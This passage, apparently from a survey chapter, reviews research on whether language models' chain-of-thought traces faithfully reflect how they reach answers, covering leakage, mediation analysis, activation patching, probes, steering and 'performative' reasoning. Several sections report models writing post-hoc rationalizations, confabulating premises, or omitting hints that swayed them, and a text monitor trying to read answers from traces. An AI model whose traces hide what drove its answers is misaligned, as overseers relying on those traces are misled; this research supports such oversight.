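The observers in these tests were small models trained for the purpose. Researchers now often ask a general-purpose language model to predict what another model will do, but such an observer may solve the task itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, using text classifiers and equal numbers of examples that the classifier had got right and wrong. An observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Some observers scored more than 70% on several datasets when they knew only the task and the class names,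 so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7).

Adding explanations changed few of the predictions. Poché and colleagues suspect that the observers relied mainly on what they already knew about the task, though the explanations may also have contained little useful information. The observers saw explanations only for worked examples, not for the cases they had to predict, so this was a harder test than measuring the simulatability of a single rationale.

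One remedy is to replace the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that an observer has to learn what each label stands for. Poché and colleagues showed that this reintroduces leakage. They tested a dummy explanation that only matched each label with its real name, such as "surgeon". It beat all the genuine methods of the same type, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

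Another approach is to have the observer read a trace and predict the model's answer to a changed question, such as the train example with an arrival time of 9. Trace A suggests 6 hours, because the model would subtract 3 from 9. Trace B fully leaks the original answer but gives the observer little basis for predicting the new one. Repeating the original answer helps only if the change to the question doesn't affect it.

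*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied this kind of test to models' explanations of their own answers and found that the explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used people and language models as observers and included reasoning traces among the explanations. The size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the new questions.

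### Pipelines that hide the question

Some researchers built two-model pipelines instead of measuring how much a rationale contributes to an answer. The second model sees only the rationale and the answer options, not the question, so they often call this design *faithful by construction*. The design comes from tasks in which the rationale is an extract from the input, such as the sentence of a document that contains the answer. For these tasks, it is often reasonable to assume that the rationale is sufficient on its own.

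Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether the assumption also holds for free-text rationales. They used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human rationale is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The second model has to choose an option based on that sentence, without seeing the question.

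The table shows its accuracy with different rationales. The joint model is a single model that produces an answer and a rationale together. Version 1.0 of CoS-E has three options per question and version 1.11 has five.

| What the answering model received | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 | e-SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human rationale | 84.84% | 68.63% | 97.67% |
| Human rationale and question | 90.42% | 80.84% | 98.72% |
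| Pipeline's rationale | 53.47% | 45.45% | 89.11% |
| Joint model's rationale | 62.00% | 53.15% | 90.52% |

Restoring the question added 5.58 points on version 1.0 and 12.21 points on version 1.11, so the human-written rationales were not always sufficient. People normally write an explanation for someone who has just read the question and leave out what that reader already knows. The gain was only about one point on e-SNLI, probably because its instructions asked for self-contained explanations.

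The quality of the rationales mattered much more. On version 1.0, accuracy was 31 points lower with the pipeline's rationales than with human ones. When Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave the answering model the question, the pipeline's rationales lowered accuracy by 12.11 points compared with the question alone, while human rationales raised it by 21.26 points. Part of this drop may come from training, because the answering model had learned only from human rationales and had no practice discounting bad ones.

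The low scores point to a problem with faithfulness by construction. A rationale supports one answer over others, so the first model has to predict the answer, at least implicitly, before it can write reasons for it. To write that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time, for example, it must already favour "have fun" over "indigestion". Yet it was trained only on questions and human-written rationales, without the answers. The joint model was trained on answers as well, and its rationales scored 8 to 9 points higher on CoS-E.

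In a pipeline, the first model therefore makes part of the decision, and the rationale doesn't explain that part. If the first model copied the colleague's guess in the train example, a reader couldn't tell from the rationale or the system's design that it had chosen the guess over the timetable.

Hase and colleagues made the guess explicit in one of their systems, which wrote a separate rationale for every possible answer and then used a classifier to compare them. It scored nearly as high as humans on their leakage-adjusted measure, and systems that were given the answer to explain generally did better than those that were not. But a system designed to justify every option also produces convincing reasons for wrong answers.

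Later experiments with larger models also suggest that a preferred answer influences the rationale. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, first recorded how likely Mistral-7B was to choose each answer to a commonsense question without a reasoning trace. When it strongly favoured one answer, its traces tended to be shorter, to give fewer reasons against the alternatives and to support that answer more often. These are correlations, and easy questions could produce the same pattern.

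Giving a model the answer in advance makes the effect easier to see. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared traces from models that were given the correct answer with traces from models that were not. Models given the answer were much more likely to state it in the first fifth of the trace and then write reasoning that led to it. Other models trained on these traces did worse than models trained on traces written without the answer, and they wrote longer traces when they had to solve a problem without being given the answer.

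An answer can still influence a model's reasoning even when the answer's distinctive words are removed from that reasoning. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures how many of these words appear in the reasoning, excluding words already in the question. Reducing this overlap did not reliably produce better training material, because a model could learn to avoid the words while still reasoning from the answer.

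### Good rationales and wrong answers in Multimodal-CoT

A rationale can also resemble a good one almost word for word and still lead to the wrong answer. *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of about 200 million parameters trained on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, many with a picture. At first the model received only the text. It got 81.63% of the questions right when it answered directly, but 69.32% when it wrote a rationale and then an answer in one output.

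To find out why, the researchers split the task between two models with the same architecture. The first wrote the rationale, and the second received the question and the rationale and chose an answer. The rationales scored 90.73 out of 100 on RougeL, which measures how much of a text matches a reference text in the same order. Even so, accuracy was 78.57%, about three points lower than without a rationale. The reference texts were the dataset's own rationales, so the score doesn't measure how much the model copied from the prompt.

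One question shows two magnets and asks whether they will attract or repel. According to the reference rationale, the north pole of one is closest to the south pole of the other, and different poles attract, so the magnets will attract. Without access to the picture, the model wrote that a south pole was closest to a south pole and that the magnets would repel. The two rationales have 46 and 47 words, of which 42 match in order. That gives a RougeL score of 2 × 42/(46 + 47), or about 90%, close to the average for the whole dataset. The mistake about the poles affects only a few words, but the answer depends on them.

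Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 errors and found invented details of this kind in 56% of them. Adding a written caption for each picture raised accuracy only to 79.37%. Giving both models numerical features extracted from the picture itself raised the RougeL score to 93.46 and accuracy to 85.31%, and corrected 60.7% of the errors involving invented details. The rationales had mostly gone wrong because the text lacked information the model needed.

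The second model could see the question throughout, so this was not a strict pipeline. A false rationale apparently misled it on questions that a model without a rationale could answer, although this did not test mediation.

### Rationales as the only input in larger models

These early systems had fewer than a billion parameters, and their makers trained each stage separately to imitate rationales written by people. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) kept the rule that the answer must come from the trace without the question. But they used a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, for both stages and rewarded it for writing traces that made the correct answer more likely. The first stage therefore learned from the answers, whereas the first model in the older pipeline was trained without them.

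The table compares accuracy before training, after training with the question hidden, and after similar training with the question still visible.

| Test | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by 6 points on the word problems in GSM8K and 13 on the exam questions in MMLU, but did not lower them on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Training also changed how the model wrote its traces. Before training, a trace for a long sum listed all the numbers and then gave a wrong total. After training, the model added the numbers one at a time, writing 6 + 89 = 95 and then 95 + 38 = 133.

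Viteri and colleagues claim only that such a trace is enough to produce the answer, not that it describes everything the model did. Copying is a problem for the design because the model can copy the whole question into a long enough trace, then solve the problem in the second stage almost as if it could still see the question. The model could also work out the answer in the first stage and pass on only that. They argue that hard problems prevent this second shortcut, because the model can't work out the answer just by reading the question. They also found that other models, including the much older GPT-2, could use the traces, which makes it unlikely that the traces are written in a private code.

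Newer tests check directly whether a trace passes on more than its answer. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut traces from stronger models into ten parts and gave weaker models the question with more and more of the trace, recording when each first answered correctly. They used competition mathematics problems from AIME. When a weaker model had to answer immediately, in 94.5% of cases its first correct answer came at or after the point where the answer was stated in the trace. When it could continue the reasoning first, 88.1% of first correct answers came before that point.

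So a partial trace that does little for a model that must answer immediately can still be useful to one that can build on it. Some of the early successes would have happened without the trace, because the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of these problems on their own. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked at 494 cases in which a model had failed without the trace but succeeded with a partial trace that did not yet give the answer. About half of these partial traces offered a way to approach the problem, and about half contained intermediate results.

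Leakage explained fewer of the correct answers on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, 64.4% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the answer, even when the weaker model had to answer at once. The model may have already known the subject or guessed well among the options. On ZebraLogic, where the answer is a grid of facts, 40.1% of first correct answers came before the trace stated the full answer. But a model forced to answer had typically seen 82.8% of the grid when it first solved the puzzle, so counting only complete answers understates the leakage.

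Other researchers now routinely check for leakage. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) recalculates how useful a partial trace is to a weaker model after excluding every case in which the trace already contains the answer. In *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), how well models did with only the first part of a trace depended on how often that part already stated the answer. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that giving one model's trace to another makes their answers agree more often, but the second model could be following the argument or just copying its conclusion.

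## Whether the answer depends on the trace

A weaker model can sometimes find the answer in a stronger model's trace even if the stronger model did not use the trace. A researcher has to vary the prompt and the trace separately to learn whether a model's answer depends on its trace.

### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) gives the standard definitions. In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients treat them with aspirin, which also affects the disease. The *natural direct effect* of the drug is the change in recovery if patients take it but take only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The *natural indirect effect* is the change if they don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have with it. A *controlled* direct effect instead fixes the aspirin at a dose the experimenter chooses.

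Natural effects are easy to measure in a language model because a researcher can pair either version of a prompt with either trace. Measuring them in people is hard, since the same patient can't be both treated and untreated.

In the train example, let P₀ be the prompt without the colleague's remark and P₁ the prompt with it, and let C₀ and C₁ be the traces the model writes from them. If $p_5$ is the probability that the model answers "5 hours", the two effects of the remark are

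$$\text{direct}=p_5(P_1,C_0)-p_5(P_0,C_0)$$

$$\text{indirect}=p_5(P_0,C_1)-p_5(P_0,C_0)$$

The table gives invented values of $p_5$ for the four combinations.

| Prompt | C₀, ending "7 − 3 = 4" | C₁, ending "The trip takes 5 hours" |
|---|---:|---:|
| P₀, without the remark | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| P₁, with the remark | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The direct effect (0.08) and the indirect effect (0.58) add up to 0.66, but the total effect of the remark is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The other 0.27 comes from the remark and the trace reinforcing each other, because the remark adds 0.35 when C₁ is in place but only 0.08 when C₀ is. Pearl shows that the two effects add up to the total in linear systems, but not necessarily in others. In an extreme case, a drug works only when taken with aspirin, aspirin alone does nothing, and the patient takes aspirin only when given the drug. Both natural effects are zero, although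 the drug cures the patient.

Paul and colleagues applied this method to reasoning traces in 2024. They had GPT-4 write an altered version of each question, such as the one about Poseidon and Neptune. They measured the indirect effect by giving a model the original question with the altered question's trace, and the direct effect by giving it the altered question with the original trace. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two older models lost with each change.

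| Test | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| StrategyQA | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On the word problems in GSM8K, ChatGPT's answers depended almost entirely on the trace, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. But when GPT-4 received a trace that didn't fit the problem, it often treated the steps as wrong and wrote correct ones. A small indirect effect can therefore mean that a model corrected the trace rather than ignored it.

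Paul and colleagues gave smaller models traces written by GPT-4. The indirect effect on GSM8K was 27.5 points for LLaMA-2-7B but only 1.4 for its chat version, which was trained on human feedback. The researchers suggest that such training may discourage faithful reasoning. Yet ChatGPT, also trained on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 57.8 points in the same experiment.

The answer seemed to depend less on the trace when problems were longer. For LLaMA-3-70B, the indirect effect fell from 66.9 points on problems with two reasoning steps to 37.5 on those with six and zero on those with seven. But the indirect effect can't exceed the model's original accuracy, so it may fall simply because the model gets fewer long problems right.

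Training can also strengthen the answer's dependence on the trace. Paul and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to change its answer when the trace supported a different one, and the indirect effect on StrategyQA rose from 32.2 to 39.9 points.

### An answer can match a trace without depending on it

When an answer follows from the trace, readers may assume that the model derived it from the trace. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on 12 models in *Breaking the Chain*, using tasks in which a fixed rule turns an intermediate result into a decision. In one task, the model marks each item of a chemistry rubric as true or false, and the weights of the true items add up to the student's grade. If someone edits the rubric, only one grade is then correct.

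The researchers first checked whether each model's decision agreed with its own intermediate result. They then edited that result and checked whether the new decision agreed with the edited version. On a fact-checking task, the models' decisions agreed with the original result in about 72% of cases on average, but with both the original and the edited result in only about 49%. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on a task that involved tracing a program's variables step by step and then predicting its output. Its answers matched its original traces 74% of the time, but matched both the original and the edited traces only 16% of the time. It could apparently work out the output from the program, which was still in the prompt.

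The prompts didn't warn the models that anyone might edit the intermediate result, so a model that noticed a conflict had some reason to trust the original material. Telling the models to prioritize the edited version had mixed results. With the strongest instruction, Qwen3-8B's score for matching both times rose from 52% to 63% on the grading task but fell from 31% to 21% on fact-checking.

The problem mostly disappeared when the models passed the intermediate result to a program that applied the rule for them. The remaining gap between the two scores was usually below 3 percentage points. Somov and colleagues conclude that the models had often struggled to apply the rule. But using the program also prevents the models from basing the decision directly on the prompt, because they no longer make the decision. Fewer failures would be expected under either explanation, and the researchers favour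 the second for the programming task.

### Activation patching

Activation patching can help find which parts of the network carry the trace's influence, which exchanging traces doesn't show. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher inserts vectors from a run on the Louvre prompt into a run on the Colosseum prompt and sees how the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" change. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" shows that the inserted vectors carry information about the landmark rather than, say, the language of the sentence.

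Patching vectors from a corrupted run into a normal one tests whether the original vectors were *necessary* for the behaviour, while patching vectors from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are *sufficient* to restore it.

These tests can disagree when a model has two ways to reach an answer. Suppose a model that answers "4 hours" can get the 4 either from the trace or by redoing the subtraction from the timetable. Corrupting the trace alone doesn't change the answer, because the model can still use the timetable. If both are corrupted, restoring the trace alone brings back the "4". Someone who ran only the first test might conclude that the model couldn't use the trace. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backup components usually compensate only in part. In one study, the backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component's role was still visible.

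### The CoT Mediation Index

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) used activation patching to measure how much a model's answer depends on a trace at each layer. They ran the model on a prompt with a trace and on one without. They then repeated the run with the trace, replacing the vectors at the trace's positions in one layer with vectors from the other run, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. If the answer became more likely, they recorded a drop of zero.

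As with switching off heads, the result needs a control. The researchers therefore also patched the same number of randomly chosen positions outside the trace and averaged the drop over several draws, eight by default. The *CoT Mediation Index* (CMI) compares the two drops at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{CMI}_\ell=\frac{\max(0,\;\Delta_{\text{trace}}-\Delta_{\text{control}})}{\max(\Delta_{\text{trace}}+\Delta_{\text{control}},\;0.001)}$$

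Suppose patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 1.2 and the control patch lowers it by 0.4. Then

$$\text{CMI}_\ell=\frac{1.2-0.4}{1.2+0.4}=0.5$$

If the answer had a 60% probability before patching, that probability falls to about 18% when the trace is patched and about 40% with the control.

Two floors keep tiny drops from producing large scores. If the drops add up to less than 0.0001, the index is zero. If they add up to between 0.0001 and 0.001, the formula divides by 0.001 instead of their sum. Drops of 0.0003 and 0.0001 therefore give 0.0002/0.001 = 0.2, not 0.5.

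Above the floors, the index measures how specific the effect is to the trace, not how large it is. Drops of 0.0012 and 0.0004 also give 0.5, although patching the trace lowers the answer's probability by only about 0.1%. Two drops of 3 give zero, even though patching the trace makes the answer about 20 times less likely. It helps to look at the drops as well as the index.

On StrategyQA, the average index across all layers was 0.0820 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning made the smaller model depend more on traces. The models differ in several ways, so this comparison can't establish that, but it does count against the idea that dependence always grows with size. Averaging over layers can also hide a strong effect in a single layer. Because phi-4 has 40 layers, an index of 0.26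 in one layer and zero in the others would produce its average of 0.0065.

The experiments were small, and the tested models had not written the traces. For StrategyQA, the researchers used the first 20 questions and built the prompts from the dataset's facts, sub-questions and evidence. They also tested DialoGPT-large, an old chatbot model, on 20 GSM8K word problems and got values from zero to 0.868. In the StrategyQA results, phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B have identical entries in every column, which looks like a mistake, so neither row is reliable.

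The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, are even harder to interpret. The researchers tested ten questions, each with a true answer and a popular false one. The "trace" in these prompts was only the sentence "Let's think step by step". Of the 20 index values, 17 were zero and the highest was 0.0092. The researchers describe this as a near-total bypass of the trace, but the trace contained no reasoning for the model to bypass.

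Even with a real trace, a low index doesn't prove that the model ignored the trace. Attention may have moved the information elsewhere before the patched layer. Suppose a head in layer 5 copies the "4" from trace A to the position where the model is about to write its answer. Patching the trace's positions in layer 20 leaves that copy untouched, so the index there could be zero even though the answer came from the trace. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues therefore take a low value to show only that the trace's positions no longer matter at that layer.

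The replacement vectors are also a problem because they come from another prompt, which has different text at the positions of the trace, or none if it is shorter. The patch can therefore insert unrelated material instead of only removing the reasoning, and the control may not fully correct for this.

### Patches with a predicted answer

A drop in probability shows that a patch disrupted the model, but not that the model was using the particular number or name in the trace. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) uses patches designed to produce one specific new answer. In the train example, such a patch would replace the vectors at the trace's "4" with vectors from a run in which the train arrives at 9 and the trace has a "6". If the model then answers "6 hours", it must have used what those vectors represent.

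Each problem was a chain of two to six lookups among facts about made-up words. The models wrote their own traces, naming the result of each lookup. The researchers changed one fact, ran the model again, and took the vectors from the place where it named the new result. They then inserted these vectors into the original run and let the model finish.

In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for patching a random position and 83% for patching the original fact in the prompt. The effect had vanished by layer 20 of 36, as one would expect if the model had already moved the information to later positions. Patching only the upper layers would have missed the effect.

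The same model, Qwen3-4B, had an average CMI of 0.0000 on StrategyQA. Information moving early can't fully explain this contrast, because the StrategyQA experiment also included the early layers. The two experiments used different tasks, and the model wrote the trace in only one of them. A model can depend heavily on its own lookups in one task and hardly at all on a trace it didn't write in another.

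Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also edited the words of the trace directly, which produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. On matched cases, editing produced it 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did, and the difference was largest on the easiest problems. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the answer depends on the trace. But patching may understate it, because the layers below the patch still process the original word and may already have passed it on. The patch was also incomplete when the old and new words had different numbers of tokens.

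The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its traces, especially on long problems. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups and 29.7% with six, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79%. Qwen3-4B's steady rate differs from the decline Paul and colleagues found in LLaMA-3-70B, and suggests that longer chains don't weaken the dependence in every model.

### Which part of the trace matters

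The answer may depend on some steps of a trace more than others. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step at a time, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They measured the effect on the margin *m*, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other token:

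$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{corrupted}}}{|m_{\text{original}}|}$$

NLDD stands for normalized logit difference decay. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75. The paper first divides both margins by the same measure of how widely the model's logits vary, so this measure cancels out.

On GSM8K, the average score was 96.7 for Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On logic problems with made-up categories, Gemma was right 99% of the time but scored −52.5. The negative score means that Gemma favoured the correct answer more strongly after a damaged, shortened trace than after a complete and correct one, so its answer did depend on the trace. Ye and colleagues interpret the score as a sign that Gemma had already settled on an answer and wrote the trace as a rationalization, but if the trace had no influence, the score would be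 near zero.

The paper also reports a "reasoning horizon", the step at which corruption does the most harm, 70% to 85% of the way through the trace. In the detailed results, however, the peak ranges from step 5 of 8 for DeepSeek on GSM8K to step 16 of 16 for both DeepSeek and Llama on the logic problems. A peak at the last step leaves no later steps in which the influence could decline. Deleting the rest of the trace also makes the scores ambiguous, because a low score may mean that the corrupted step didn't matter or that the earlier steps were already enough.

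In reasoning models with longer traces, the answer's dependence on the text declines more clearly as the trace goes on. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that three newer models typically settled on their final answer closer to the middle of the trace than to the end. When they changed 20% of the numbers before that point in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. The comparison is somewhat biased towards this result, because when they changed the earlier numbers they also removed the later text, which might have corrected the errors. Changing half of the later numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs.

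### Dependence without disclosure

A trace can be faithful, in the sense of being the reasoning that produced the answer, only if the answer depends on it. An explanation that had no effect on the answer could still happen to describe the model's process correctly, but we would need other evidence that it did.

Even if the answer depends on the trace, this doesn't guarantee that the trace shows how the model reached it. The model may use only the trace's conclusion and ignore the earlier steps, and swapping whole traces can't rule this out. The trace may also leave out what determined its contents, as trace B does if its 5 came from the colleague.

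Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found this pattern in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They added a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A" to multiple-choice questions, always suggesting an answer that the model had not originally chosen. They then took the traces that didn't mention the hint and gave them to the model with the original, hint-free question. In all nine combinations of three small models and three question sets, these traces made the suggested answer more likely. For Llama-3-8B, the hint's indirect effect, through the trace, was larger than its direct effect on two of the three sets. Some traces did this partly by making the other answers less likely.

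How much of the hint's effect passed through the trace also depended on the hint's form. Most of the effect was direct when the prompt's metadata gave the suggested answer, but most of it passed through the trace when black squares marked that answer. But when Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, received the metadata hint, its traces made the suggested answer less likely.

Another language model judged whether each trace mentioned the hint. It caught only 31% of the mentions that people found, so some of the traces it classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned the professor. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions did not change.

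They argue that a trace which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. When they sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma-3-4B, there was nearly a 90% chance that at least one mentioned the professor. But a user normally sees only one trace, and it may leave out the professor.

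## Whether the answer is settled before the trace is written

A model that gives the same answer whatever its trace contains may have a *pre-committed answer*, one it reached before writing the trace. A low CoT Mediation Index is consistent with this but doesn't show when the model reached the answer.

The model's internal state before the trace begins gives more direct evidence. Attention only carries information forward, so the vectors at the question can't contain anything from the trace. If a researcher can read the answer there, it came from the prompt alone. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool that turns internal vectors into ranked lists of words, and gives an example from the small open model Gemma-3-4B. The prompt asked a question whose answer was Canberra and told the model to think step by step. From layer 25 of 34 onward, the tool ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark,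 long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning.

### A probe built from average states

To find out how often this happens, researchers use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple kind. They gave a model 500 yes-or-no questions and recorded its vector at the last token before the trace, which was the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the vectors for the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

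$$w=\mu_{\text{yes}}-\mu_{\text{no}}$$

To predict the answer to a new question, they compared the direction of its vector *x* with the direction of *w*:

$$s=\frac{x\cdot w}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 1) for "no". Then *w* is (2, 0). A new vector of (2, 1) scores 0.89, which points to "yes", while (−1, 2) scores −0.45, which points to "no".

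Cox and colleagues measured the probe's success by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" question higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. A useless probe has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

The researchers tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, on four tasks. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether a statement followed from clues about the order of some objects, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers randomized which answer was labeled A and which B, so a probe could not succeed by predicting the letter. The table gives the range of AUCs across the five models and the models' average accuracy.

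| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

The probes were almost perfect on the two tasks where writing a trace barely helped, and worst on logical deduction, where writing one helped most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models work out much of the answer to logical deduction problems while writing the trace.

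That explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points from writing a trace, more than any other model, yet it also had the highest AUC, 0.878. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest AUC, 0.688. It was right only 62% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so it may often have been guessing, and a guess made during sampling is hard to predict from any earlier state.

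The probe may be detecting a general concept rather than the answer itself. When the researchers used the matrix that produces the logits to convert *w* into words, they tended to get general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. They suggest that *w* represents an idea like implausibility, which determines the answer once the model applies it to a particular question.

### Steering the answer

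A probe can predict an answer from information that the model never uses. Cox and colleagues therefore tried *steering*, which means adding a multiple of *w* to the model's vectors as it writes:

$$\tilde{x}_t=x_t+\alpha w$$

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The steering was applied in one layer, at every token after the prompt, on questions the model had originally answered correctly.

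As a control, the researchers also steered along random vectors of the same length as *w* and at right angles to it. Steering along *w* changed more answers than random steering in every combination of model and task. The effect of random steering levelled off at about 50%, the rate expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. Random steering disrupted the larger models less, so the difference was clearest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two tests used slightly different questions, since the random one included some the model had originally got wrong.

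The steered traces had two characteristic faults. In *confabulation*, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. One model had correctly rejected a sentence about Lionel Messi as implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. In *non-entailment*, the premises are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Gemma 2 2B repeated in its trace the prompt's premise that limes were the cheapest of three fruits, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

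In a random sample of 200 traces where steering had produced a wrong answer, another language model, GPT-5-mini, found 47 with only false premises, 40 with only a conclusion that didn't follow, 108 with both faults and 5 with neither. When it classified the same traces again, 81.5% received the same label. The share with both faults generally rose with stronger steering, and some of those traces were close to nonsense, so part of the effect was ordinary damage to the model.

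Cox and colleagues argue that damage can't fully explain the results, because a model has to reason fairly well to invent a false premise that supports a particular conclusion. They also take non-entailment as evidence that the answer can change independently of the trace. But they steered the tokens of the final answer as well as those of the trace, so they may have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no".

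Stopping the steering before the answer begins would distinguish between these explanations. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports such a test using emotional steering instead, with researchers pushing models towards emotions such as fear while the models made choices about risk. On several tasks, steering only the thinking had broadly the same effect as steering everything. In those cases, much of the influence apparently passed through the trace. The same might be true of confabulation, where the invented premise could itself help change the answer.

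### Deleting the trace and replacing it

Cox and colleagues also changed the text of the traces. They took 50 correct responses for each model and task. In one test, they replaced the trace with three dots and had the model finish the sentence "So the best answer is:". In the other, they had GPT-5 make small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table shows how often the answer changed, with the range across the five models.

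| Task | Trace deleted | Wrong trace supplied |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anachronisms | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Deleting the trace changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on the sports task, where deletion changed 52% of answers for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On the anachronisms task, deletion rarely changed the answer, but a wrong trace changed more than half of the answers in every model.

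These results are compatible because the model can use both the question and the trace. Suppose that in the train example the timetable alone gives "4" a lead of 2 logits over "5". A correct trace adds 1 to that lead, and a trace containing 7 − 3 = 5 subtracts 3. If these are the only possible answers, the probability of "4" is 88% without a trace, 95% with the correct trace and 27% with the wrong one. The model doesn't need the trace to answer correctly, but the wrong trace still changes its answer. Cox and colleagues describe the early answer as one the model already has but can change when the text in its context supports a different one.

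Deleting the trace can show that a model is able to answer without it, but not that the model had the answer beforehand. On logical deduction, deleting the trace changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, yet the probe's AUC for that model was only 0.690. The state before the trace may have held the answer in a form that this simple probe couldn't read. Or the model may have worked out the answer at the few tokens between the dots and its reply. The prompt still contained four worked examples with full traces, which may have made the questions easier to answer without a new one.

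### Performative reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

The models in these experiments wrote short traces and had no special training in reasoning. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They call reasoning *performative* when a model is already highly confident of its final answer but keeps writing without revealing this. The term describes a mismatch between the text and the model's internal state, and doesn't imply that the model intends to mislead.

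They cut each trace off at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. An *attention probe* read the model's internal vectors up to that point. *Forced answering* ended the reasoning there and made the model choose an option immediately. A *monitor*, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and either named the option the model seemed to have chosen or marked the choice as unclear.

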